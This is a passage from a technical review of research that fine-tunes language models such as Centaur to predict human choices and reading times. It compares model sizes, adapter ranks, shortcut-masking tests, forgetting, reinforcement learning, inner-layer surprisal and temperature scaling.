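*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* gives that detail for eighteen experiments from Psych-201 that were not in Psych-101. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. They focus on five Qwen and three Llama models because some of the others can process only part of a long session.

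Model size hardly mattered on the experiments used for training. The eight models scored between 0.509 and 0.537 for new participants, and Centaur scored 0.524 when Oh and Gobet re-ran it. Fine-tuning improved the scores by 0.188 on average, while the largest Qwen scored only 0.019 better than the smallest, despite having 23 times as many parameters.

On the new experiments, the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger ones were clearly better. On the Psych-101 experiments, a Qwen model ten times the size of another predicted better by 0.062 before tuning and by 0.014 after. On the new experiments, its advantage was 0.118 before tuning and 0.104 after. Training on an experiment therefore closes most of the gap between small and large models on that experiment, but not on others.

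All fourteen tuned models beat the best untuned one, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, on the trained experiments. Only three did so on the new experiments: the tuned Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. This comparison can understate how well tuning transfers, because it sets small tuned models against a much larger untuned one. Compared with its own untuned version, each of the eight models improved on the new experiments by about 0.08 to 0.12, roughly half the average gain on the trained experiments.

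One experiment, in which people estimate the probability of getting an electric shock, also strongly affects these averages. The models score between 3 and 4 on it because so many numbers are possible. Without this experiment, the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama would also beat the best untuned model. The tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen averages 0.79 across all eighteen experiments, better than Centaur's 0.82, but the two are level when this one is excluded.

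The next table avoids the problem by including only the fifteen experiments with a fixed set of options. Scores are on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, so higher is better here.

| New experiments (Oh and Gobet) | Qwen 0.6B, tuned | Qwen 14B, tuned | Qwen 14B, untuned | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions (2) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Two-step games (2) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
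| Learning from rewards (4) | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Language, perception and arithmetic (7) | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Psych-101 has many experiments like those in the top three rows, where the smallest tuned Qwen predicts people slightly better than an untuned model 23 times its size. It does much worse than that model in the bottom row, where the experiments include judging whether sentences are grammatical, working out which object a speaker means, and naming the colour of a printed word. These tasks require knowledge of language, and training on key presses probably adds little of it. Much of the advantage of size on new experiments therefore comes from experiments that are unlike the training data. Each row contains only a few experiments, so the exact figures could easily change.

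Tuning sometimes made predictions worse. On the colour-naming experiment, it raised the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen's score from 0.28 to 0.63, where lower is better. On one of the two-step games, Centaur scored 0.46 and an untuned Llama with 8 billion parameters scored 0.26, even though Centaur had been trained on several games of this type.

### Trading adapter rank against model size

A small model can make up for its size on the experiments it was trained on by using a higher-rank adapter, which has more trainable weights. A rank-64 adapter for a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights has 128,000 trainable numbers, while a rank-4 adapter for a table of 5,000 by 5,000 has 40,000. The smaller model can therefore have more trainable weights for fitting the new data, even though it starts with less knowledge.

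Oh and Gobet tried ranks from 4 to 64. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.513 at rank 64, slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen's 0.516 at rank 4. The smallest model to match Centaur had 8 billion parameters at rank 4, 3 billion at rank 8 (the rank Centaur itself uses), 1.7 billion at rank 16 and 0.6 billion at rank 32. These thresholds are approximate, because some models' scores differ by less than 0.01, and Centaur's own scores changed by a median of 0.006 when Oh and Gobet re-ran it with newer software.

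The tests on new experiments used only rank 16, so nobody knows whether a larger adapter also helps there. It might make predictions worse by letting the model learn more about the particular experiments in Psych-101. A psychologist who wants predictions for a familiar task could reasonably choose a small model with a large adapter, but for an unfamiliar task the only tested way to improve predictions is to use a larger model.

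More participants would not help much either. Oh and Gobet trained on a sixteenth of the data and then doubled the amount four times. The largest Qwen gained 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 from the successive doublings. Every subset included all 160 experiments, so these gains came from more people doing the same tasks. Adding new kinds of experiment might help much more, since the models perform so differently on experiments inside and outside the training set, but that would need a separate test.

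The narrow range of scores on trained experiments suggests that the models may be close to the limit of what anyone could predict from these transcripts. People are partly random, so even a perfect theory would leave some of their choices unexplained. Oh and Gobet propose using small tuned models to estimate this limit. If a psychologist's theory predicts choices much less well than the model does, the theory is missing a pattern. They recommend this only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. Even there, the limit could come from the training method, since they used low-rank adapters and never trained all the weights.

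### From surveys and economic games to laboratory choices

Training a model on one kind of human behaviour can make it worse at predicting another. Kolluri and colleagues tuned SOCRATES on answers in social science experiments, and Yutong Xie and colleagues (2025) tuned Be.FM on behavioural-science papers, economic games and personality questionnaires. Oh and Gobet tested both models. The table shows averages across 46 Psych-101 experiments, so the scores cannot be compared with those above.

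| Model | Tuned on | Score on Psych-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Nothing | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B | Psych-101 | 0.64 |
| Be.FM 8B | Papers, games, personality | 0.99 |
| Hermes 8B | General instructions | 0.98 |
| SOCRATES 8B | Social science experiments | 15.07 |
| Qwen 14B | Nothing | 0.87 |
| Qwen 14B | Psych-101 | 0.64 |
| SOCRATES 14B | Social science experiments | 8.65 |

A score of 8.65 means the larger SOCRATES model typically gave a person's actual response a probability of about 1 in 5,700. Many of these experiments offer two keys, so guessing between them would score only 0.69. SOCRATES must have put nearly all of its probability either on text that was not a permitted answer or on the wrong key.

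The format of the answers probably explains most of this. Kolluri and colleagues' data record many answers as numbers on a scale, while most Psych-101 responses are letters. When people pressed a letter to choose between money now and more money later, SOCRATES 14B scored 12.23 and the untuned Qwen scored 0.70. When people gave a percentage, SOCRATES scored 2.92 and Qwen scored 2.58. The pattern isn't perfect, because SOCRATES also did badly on an experiment in which people answered with one of nine numbers.

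*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested twenty models on surveys, economic games and related tasks. The SOCRATES models given ordinary fine-tuning never produced a usable answer in a game where the choices are "push" and "pull". They also scored 0% on multiple-choice economics questions, where guessing among four letters would give 25%. Versions trained on contrasting pairs of answers scored 40% and 70%. Training on human data therefore doesn't have to destroy a model's ability to answer in other formats, though these versions also used a learning rate ten times lower, which may have protected them.

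Oh and Gobet suggest a conflict between predicting a population and following one person's choices. This conflict may also worsen the score, but the format worsens it so much that researchers can't tell from the score how much the conflict contributes. They could separate the two effects by comparing only the probabilities that SOCRATES gives to the permitted keys.

Be.FM's much smaller deficit doesn't require the same explanation, because its behavioural data may have done no harm. Be.FM started from an instruction-tuned Llama, and Hermes, which had general instruction training but no special behavioural data, did about equally badly. Oh and Gobet also report that Be.FM gained modestly on tasks related to its training.

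### Centaur on surveys and games

Huang and colleagues also tested Centaur, which ranked second of the twenty models at matching the spread of people's answers but eighteenth at predicting individuals. The standard deviation of its answers was 93% of that of people's answers, compared with 53% to 70% for the six general models assessed on this measure, which included recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

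In one task, the models predicted answers to personality questions from a person's age, race and gender. Centaur's answers were closer to the human distribution than any other model's, at a distance of 0.43, compared with 0.73 for the best general model and 0.26 for resampled human answers. But Centaur predicted the person's own answer only 24.7% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the best model. Guessing among the five options would be correct 20% of the time.

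Part of this contrast comes from the scoring, as it did with SOCRATES, since a model that varies its answers realistically will often fail to predict a particular person's answer. But matching the population well is still no substitute for predicting individuals, and a researcher who needs individual predictions would do better with a general model here.

How closely Centaur matched the population also depended on how Huang and colleagues asked for the answers. When the models had to state the percentages directly, Centaur came last of the seventeen models compared. In economic games, its distance from people rose from 16.9 when it gave answers one at a time to 32.3 when it stated percentages, while that of Llama 3.3 fell from 24.2 to 10.5. Centaur could produce a realistic range of answers but not describe it, whereas most general models were better at describing the range than at producing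 it.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models themselves, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, using rank-8 adapters and about 649,000 examples from economic games, personality surveys and research papers. The match to people's distributions improved by 46% to 63%, and the prediction of individuals by 4.0% to 12.3%. It is encouraging that both improved, because with SOCRATES one had improved while the other got worse.

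However, these gains are mostly in predicting how new people behave on familiar tasks. Eleven of the twelve kinds of task in the test also appeared in training. The exceptions were the economics questions and the push-or-pull game, which Huang and colleagues held out completely. The overall percentages therefore don't measure how well the tuned models would predict behaviour in an unfamiliar game.

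### Did the models learn the tasks or a shortcut?

Critics doubt that Centaur uses the task at all, because a model can often predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices alone. Bowers and colleagues (2025) and others object that a good average fit cannot show whether Centaur uses the task or only the earlier choices.

Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu (2025) removed the task description and the feedback from Centaur's prompts, leaving little more than the person's earlier choices. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) removed the instructions, and in another test replaced them with instructions that contradicted the task. Each study covered four experiments, and in both, Centaur kept most of its accuracy when information was removed. Namazova and colleagues objected that Centaur's simulated participants often fail to adapt as people do when the better option changes.

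Oh and Gobet repeated the removal more systematically, with eight of their tuned models and 27 experiments. In one, people decide whether to plant trees that differ in how leafy and branchy they are. The full transcript has the instructions, the features of each tree, the key pressed and the points won. Oh and Gobet first removed the instructions. They then replaced the details with vague phrases, so that the transcript mentions only "a tree" and "some points", and added a line listing the permitted keys. Finally, they removed everything except that line and the choices.

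They measured how much of its advantage over guessing a model retained:

R = (ln k − score after removal) / (ln k − original score),

where k is the number of options. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. On average, it was 0.84 without the instructions, −0.12 with the details masked and −0.26 with only the choices. Oh and Gobet conclude that masking what people saw destroys 75.7% of what the models had learned.

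R fell by 1.26, from 1 to −0.26, and masking the details accounted for 75.7% of that fall. Masking removed about 96% of the original advantage. But a few experiments in which the models did far worse than guessing have a large effect on the average.

Oh and Gobet also ran the same test on Centaur. The table shows Centaur's scores in six of the experiments, alongside published scores for the specialised models.

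| Experiment | Full transcript | No instructions | Details masked | Choices only | Guessing | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between gambles | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Two slot machines | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Thirty linked options | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.62 | 3.40 | 2.76 |
| Planting trees | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
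| Products rated by experts | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Spaceships | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The critics are clearly wrong about trees and products. Without the details, Centaur does no better than guessing, so its predictions must have depended on them. They have a point about gambles, though. Even when Centaur isn't given the prizes or their probabilities, it predicts people's choices better than a specialised model that is. People choose several times in the same problem, so their previous choices are very informative. In the experiment with thirty options, which Xie and Zhu used, Centaur also beats the specialised model with the choices alone, though it loses half of its advantage over guessing.

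The spaceship result exaggerates the loss. On each trial, people see two of four spaceships. The full transcript names the two, but the masked transcript leaves them out, so the model has to spread its probability over four keys, while the calculation of R assumes a choice between two. Guessing among four would score 1.39, so the model's score of 1.18 is better than guessing, not worse. Three of the 27 experiments are games of this type, and they pull the average down sharply.

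According to the published scores, Centaur keeps a little under half of its advantage in the median experiment when the details are masked, and about a quarter when only the choices remain. The shortcut is real, but it usually accounts for less than half of what Centaur can predict.

Even that may overstate how much the model needs the details, because vague transcripts can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information. In two experiments, the model predicted better when the descriptions were removed than when vague ones were left in. Oh and Gobet suggest that a model may read "some points" as a real outcome. Training another model on masked transcripts from the start would give a better estimate of how much can be predicted without the details.

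They also tested whether the order of earlier trials affects the tuned models' predictions only when it should. In one experiment, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and the trials are unrelated. Shuffling the earlier trials barely changed the predictions. In another, people choose between money now and money later, and each offer depends on their last answer. Shuffling did change the predictions there. A model that only continued recent runs of key presses would probably have been sensitive to order in both experiments, so the results are good evidence against the crudest kind of shortcut, although they come from only two experiments.

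### Which objections remain

The masking test supports Liu and Ding on instructions, since the models kept 84% of their advantage without them. This counts less heavily against the models because in many experiments the trials themselves show what the keys do and what earns points, so a reader could work out the task without instructions. Centaur's predictions do get worse when the missing instructions contain something essential. In a game about navigating an underground railway, the instructions specify which key leads in which direction, and removing them worsened Centaur's score from 1.16 to 1.46.

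The test does not address the objection from Namazova and colleagues either, because that objection concerns sessions that the model simulates by itself, and Oh and Gobet did not run such simulations. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether these models can extrapolate to outcomes more extreme than any in Psych-101.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that even good predictions would not show that the model works like a mind, because very different mechanisms can produce the same responses. They add that a close match is unsurprising when a model has been trained to reproduce people's responses. They gave untuned language models information about the rewards in the two-step game and report a fit comparable to Centaur's. If this result holds, a model can fit people's choices in that game, including the magic-carpet version, without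 being trained on human choices.

Da Pelo and colleagues' experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. It used 300 decisions per model, whereas the magic-carpet test had 9,702 responses. They also estimated each probability by prompting the model for the same decision 150 times, at a setting meant to make its answers nearly identical. The remaining variation may have little to do with the probability the model assigns to each option. They call the comparison with Centaur descriptive.

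Oh and Gobet agree with the general point and don't present their models as theories of the mind. For someone who only wants predictions, the objection about instructions matters more. A new study often differs from an old one mainly in what it tells people to do, for example to avoid losses instead of earning as much as possible. Removing instructions can't show whether a model's predictions would reflect such a change. Liu and Ding's test with contradictory instructions comes closer to showing this, but Oh and Gobet ran no similar test.

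## Can a model be made more humanlike at less cost?

Tuning on human data has made some models worse at predicting text, doing maths or planning. Researchers could limit this damage by training more gently. They could also leave the weights unchanged and alter how they extract predictions from the model. A third option is to train the model on the kind of text that human readers know, instead of on those readers' behaviour.

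### Why fine-tuning makes a model forget

A model uses the same weights for everything it predicts, but fine-tuning usually measures errors only on the new data. A change to the weights that reduces those errors can therefore make other predictions worse without raising the loss. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Limited capacity is another cause, as Marek, Cho and colleagues show in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026). A language model can typically store 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, so a small model trained on a huge amount of text has little space left. They trained a six-million-parameter model on Spanish after it had been trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter could improve without that loss if the further training also penalised changes to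 its earlier predictions.

This may help explain why Centaur seemed to lose less than smaller models tuned on the same experiments. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens come to about 210 per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1,900 for the 8-billion one. But the evidence on model size is mixed. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters.

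### Gentler training

The usual defence against losing other capabilities is replay, which mixes general text back into the training data. Replay may also help the model learn the new task. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that it could make training up to about twice as data-efficient.

Developers rarely publish their pretraining text, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues minimise

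L_new + λ · KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ),

where L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data, and the KL penalty applies to general text that the original model wrote. They fine-tuned a small Llama assistant on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, and the penalty prevented almost all of that loss.

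Kiegeland and colleagues used a penalty of the same form, but probably computed it only on their training sentences. Extending it to general text might have prevented some of the repetition in their models' writing. It could not have prevented all of the loss in other capabilities, because people's reading times come from ordinary prose, and a model can fit them only by changing its predictions for ordinary prose. Replay looks more promising for Psych-101, where the transcripts have a distinctive format. A model could in principle learn to predict key presses there without changing its other predictions.

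The evidence on whether low-rank adapters reduce forgetting is mixed. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that they do in encoders, and *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes them as reducing forgetting but learning the new task less well. But when Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on maths, the adapter learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning.

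*A Deafening Silence* (2026) suggests that adapters reduce forgetting mainly because they don't change the output layer, which turns the model's last vector into a score for each word. When training could change that layer too, an adapter led to more forgetting than full fine-tuning, although its learning rate was also ten times higher. In full fine-tuning of a Qwen model on Korean text, an adjustment confined to the output layer cut forgetting from 0.63 to 0.20 nats without reducing what the model learned.

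Fine-tuning with an adapter is also reversible, however much the tuned model forgets. The original weights stay frozen, so removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. A psychologist can use Centaur to predict participants' behaviour, then switch off the adapter and use Llama for maths. This doesn't help when a single task needs both humanlike behaviour and the original model's abilities. A simulated pupil, for example, should make a child's mistakes in arithmetic but still follow a long conversation.

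Reinforcement learning may also cause less forgetting than imitation. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on maths, chemistry and the use of software tools. They trained some copies to imitate example answers and rewarded others when their own answers were correct. When both groups performed similarly on the new task, the rewarded copies kept much more of their ability on six unrelated benchmarks. Forgetting depended on how far a model had moved from the original on the new task, measured by KL divergence, and a curve based on that distance accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

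Suppose A and B are both correct answers, and a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.1. Rewarding correct answers mostly strengthens A, because the model already produces it more often. Imitating examples that always answer B requires a much bigger change. Forgetting seems to depend more on the size of this change than on the training method. In a small image-recognition experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed correct examples that were as close as possible to the original model's predictions. A model that imitated them forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

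Human data may leave less room for this advantage. If 60% of people choose one option and 40% the other, only one pair of probabilities matches that split, so training has no closer solution to find. Rewarding a model for guessing one person's choice would also teach it to always pick the majority option. That would be right 60% of the time, compared with 52% if the model chose in the same proportions as people.

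Researchers have mostly used adapters to train on behavioural data, including for Centaur and the survey models. Oh and Gobet varied the adapter's rank but reported general abilities at only one setting. Kiegeland and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that it reduced the gains in fit as well as the losses. Eisape and colleagues trained on people's guesses and the actual next word together, which is close to replay, though both came from the same passages.

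### Reinforcement learning on human choices

In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) avoided majority guessing by having the model predict what percentage of people would choose each option. Their dataset, choices13k, consists of choices between gambles, such as choosing between a certain $27 and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. They trained on 13,102 problems and tested on 1,462 others.

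For each problem, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant wrote twelve answers, each with its reasoning followed by a prediction. The reward for an answer was

1 − |predicted share − actual share|,

plus a smaller reward for using the right format. Training made answers with above-average rewards more likely. For comparison, they trained other copies to write the human percentages directly, without reasoning. One version of this imitation counted the whole answer towards the loss, and the other counted only the human data, as Centaur's training did. The table gives the mean squared error on the test problems, with shares measured from 0 to 1.

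| Training (Zhu and colleagues) | Qwen 7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None, with reasoning | 0.0694 | – |
| Imitation, whole answer | 0.0144 | 0.0162 |
| Imitation, human data only | 0.0155 | 0.0163 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0148 | 0.0526 |

The three methods worked about equally well for Qwen, each reducing the typical error from about 26 percentage points to 12. A neural network that Peterson and colleagues built for these gambles in 2021 did slightly better, with a typical error of about 11 percentage points.

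Reinforcement learning has the advantage of also producing an explanation, which affects the prediction. When the researchers gave the untuned Qwen the tuned model's reasoning without its final answer, the untuned model's error fell to 0.0212. The reasoning alone therefore provided about 88% of the improvement from tuning. Reasoning from the imitation models gave no such benefit. The useful explanations mostly compared the gambles' average payoffs and mentioned people's dislike of risk. Twenty volunteers, mainly researchers and graduate students, preferred them to the original model's explanations 61.5% of the time.

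Reinforcement learning took far more computation than imitation, with 80 hours on four H100 graphics processors compared with about five hours on one slower processor. It was also less stable. In early runs, the model learned to calculate both average payoffs and then predict 50% for every problem. The researchers fixed this by no longer dividing each reward by the spread of rewards for the same problem. The method also worked poorly with the smaller Gemma model, which rarely compared the average payoffs. Reinforcement learning may mostly bring out knowledge that a model already has, and a weak model has less of it.

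Zhu and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can match imitation at predicting choices. They did not test maths, general knowledge or text prediction after training, so their experiment does not show whether reinforcement learning on human data preserves more of the model's other abilities than imitation does.

### Reading predictions from inner layers

A language model processes each word through a stack of layers, and researchers normally calculate the word's surprisal from the last one. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi and colleagues fed the vector from an earlier layer straight into the output layer, a technique called the logit lens. They also tried a version that adds an adjustment for each layer, trained on ordinary text. Neither method tunes the model on human behavioural data.

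The study covered 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. The table divides the models' layers into fifths and shows how much surprisal from each fifth improved the prediction of human data, averaged over models. In the Maze task, people choose between two possible next words, and the computer records how long they take.

| Human data | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
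| Dundee, gaze duration | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| ZuCo, gaze duration | 34.8 | 35.4 | 32.0 | 23.1 | 9.8 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |

On Dundee, the second fifth of the layers fitted gaze durations about 70% better than the last fifth. With each model's best layer, larger models generally fitted human data at least as well as smaller ones, except on the Maze task on Natural Stories, where they still did worse.

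Early layers use context less, and their surprisals resemble those of a bigram model. This agrees with Michaelov and Levy's finding that n-gram-like models predict reading times best. The Maze task forces people to work out how a word fits the sentence before they continue, which may be why later layers predict Maze data better.

*The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) points out that the study chose the best layer separately for each dataset and measured the fit on the same data. This could favour large models, which have up to 64 layers to choose from, compared with six in the smallest. But chance can't easily explain the whole result, because in models with over a billion parameters, typically about 80% of the inner layers beat the best final-layer score in the same model family.

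However, no single layer is best for everything. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites evidence that shallow layers are a better fit for natural reading and deep layers for difficult syntax. The results are also weaker across languages. In tests on 13 languages, the last layer was rarely the best, but the best layers tended to be later than in English. Larger models still did worse in several languages.

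*Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) predicts reading times from a layer's whole vector rather than from a single surprisal value computed from it. It uses mGPT, a multilingual model with 24 layers and 2,048 numbers in each vector. The table shows how much each predictor reduced the squared error for gaze duration (in squared milliseconds; higher is better).

| Text | Ordinary surprisal | Best layer's surprisal | Best layer's vector |
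|---|---|---|---|
| English, Provo | 40 | 41 | 57 |
| English, encyclopedia-style | 51 | 97 | 140 |
| Greek | 276 | 269 | 159 |
| Hebrew | 51 | 64 | 21 |
| Russian | 89 | 90 | 4 |
| Turkish | 187 | 188 | −14 |

Tsipidi and colleagues conclude that vectors from early layers predict early measures of reading better than surprisal does. This is true of first fixation duration in every language except Turkish, but of gaze duration only in English. The scores also varied widely between test portions, so some of the differences may be noise. Overfitting could be part of the problem, because the regression estimates 2,048 coefficients and a corpus like Provo has only 2,746 words.

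Inner-layer surprisal helped less here than in the study of 21 models. For gaze duration, the best layer was always the last or the one before it, and the gain over ordinary surprisal was small on four of the six texts. Tsipidi and colleagues, who tested no models above 1.3 billion parameters, suggest that model size matters because only larger models seem to benefit from early layers.

### Changing the temperature

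Researchers can also flatten the model's predictions. Dividing the model's word scores by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities changes each probability p_k to

p_k^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all possible next words or word pieces. A temperature above 1 makes likely words less likely and unlikely words more likely, but keeps their order. If s is the original surprisal, the new one is

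s/T + log₂ Σ p_j^(1/T).

Dividing s by T doesn't affect a regression's fit, because the coefficient adjusts to compensate. Any gain must therefore come from the logarithm of the sum, which is larger when the model spreads its probability over more words. Suppose a model gives the actual next word a probability of 0.8 in two contexts, for a surprisal of 0.32 bits in each. In one context a single alternative has the remaining 0.2, and in the other four alternatives share it equally. At a temperature of 2.5, the surprisals become 0.65 and 1.21 bits. Temperature scaling thus adds information about how uncertain the model was before the word appeared. *The Depth of a Prediction* cites independent evidence from 2023 that this kind of uncertainty improves predictions of reading times in three of four datasets.

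In *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2023) tried temperatures from 1 to 10 with four sizes of GPT-2. The fit to reading times improved for every model on all three corpora, by 23% to 43% on Dundee, 60% to 89% on Natural Stories and 14% to 24% on Brown. The best temperature was usually around 2.5. Larger models improved more, although the smallest still fitted best.

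Most of the improvement came from words that GPT-2 splits into several pieces. The formula adds the logarithm of the sum once for each piece, so these words gain the most surprisal. They also tend to be long or rare. Part of the better fit may therefore come from how the model divides words rather than from its uncertainty resembling a reader's.

Raising the temperature makes the model's probabilities less well calibrated to the text. For GPT-2 small on the Dundee corpus, the average gap between the model's confidence in its top prediction and its accuracy rose from 1.4 to 28.7 percentage points. Perplexity should rise too, since the original probabilities were already well calibrated. Setting the temperature back to 1 reverses both effects. The same method could reduce overconfidence in predictions of people's choices, but it could not restore the accuracy lost in post-training.

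### Matching the text to the reader

If models predict reading behaviour poorly because their training text differs from what people have read, researchers can change the training text. *Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times* (Škrjanec and Demberg, 2026) used eye-tracking data from 43 biology students and 32 physics students. All read the same twelve short German textbook passages, six on biology and six on physics. Students read passages from their own subject faster, especially the technical terms.

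The researchers trained copies of a small German GPT-2 to predict the next word in about 10.6 million words of biology or 6.5 million words of physics, taken from Wikipedia and a popular science magazine. The training used no reading times. The researchers then used the biology model to predict biology students' reading times on every passage, including the physics ones, and the physics model to predict physics students'. As a control, they matched the model to the subject of the passage instead of the reader's subject. The table shows how much surprisal improved the regression's log-likelihood. Go-past time runs from when the eyes first land on a word until they move beyond it, including any return to earlier text.

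| Surprisal from | Gaze duration | Go-past time | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.2 | 110.6 | 141.3 |
| Model matched to the passage | 83.6 | 114.5 | 145.4 |
| Model matched to the reader | 85.8 | 154.6 | 175.8 |

Matching the model to the reader improved the fit by 40% for go-past time and 24% for total reading time. Matching it to the passage improved the fit by only about 3%, although both methods used the same trained models. The benefit for these measures therefore comes from matching the reader's knowledge, which supports Oh and Linzen's argument that models' excess knowledge is part of the mismatch. For gaze duration, the two methods did about equally well. The figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because Škrjanec and Demberg chose the amount of training that gave the best fit to these same readers.

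At first, training improved both the fit to readers and text prediction, with perplexity falling on text from both sciences and on general Wikipedia text for roughly the first 256 steps. With longer training, perplexity on general text rose again for every model except the biology adapter, and the fit to readers eventually declined in most cases. The adapters fit the two later measures best after 4,096 steps, while the fully tuned models peaked at about 1,024.

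This is direct evidence that a better fit to readers doesn't always require worse text prediction. It doesn't refute the trade-off that Kiegeland and colleagues found, though. They tried to correct errors that a model makes about readers in general, whereas much of the gain here comes from differences between two groups of readers.

Suitable training text can also help a model predict human decisions. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) reports that a model trained on arithmetic can predict people's choices between gambles, or between money now and money later.

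### Comparing the methods

| Method | Gain in fit | Loss of ability | Human data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on choices | Error down 79%, about the same as imitation | Not measured | Choice shares for 13,102 problems |
| Surprisal from inner layers | About 70% on Dundee, little in mGPT | None, as the weights stay the same | Enough to choose a layer |
| Whole vectors from inner layers | Large for some measures and languages, negative for others | None, as the weights stay the same | Enough to fit 2,048 coefficients |
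| Temperature | 14% to 89% | Calibration to the text, until reset | Enough to choose one number |
| Text matched to readers | 11% to 40% | Little at first, then worse prediction of general text | Readers' backgrounds, and enough to choose when to stop |

These gains are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models, data and regressions. The direct comparisons are all between similar methods, such as reinforcement learning and imitation, or adapters and full fine-tuning. None of these studies compared gentler training, leaving the weights unchanged, and using reader-matched text on the same readers.

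The fairest comparison is between temperature scaling and tuning on reading times, since both studies used GPT-2 and first-pass reading times from the Dundee corpus. Temperature scaling improved the fit of the small, medium and large models by 23%, 42% and 40%. Kiegeland and colleagues improved it by 43%, 33% and 55% when they tuned the weights on Dundee without a penalty, but by only 9% to 30% when they tuned on a different corpus and tested on Dundee. Choosing a single temperature may therefore give much of the improvement that thousands of training steps do, although the two studies used different regressions and both chose their best setting on the test data.

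For researchers who only want to predict reading times, it makes sense to try a different temperature or layer before tuning the weights. Changing the temperature or layer is less useful for simulating people. An inner layer may give humanlike surprisals but poor text, and a high temperature makes a model's writing more random without giving it a participant's habits or memory of earlier trials. A model that simulates participants probably still needs training on human behaviour, preferably with an adapter that researchers can switch off and with replay to protect its other abilities.
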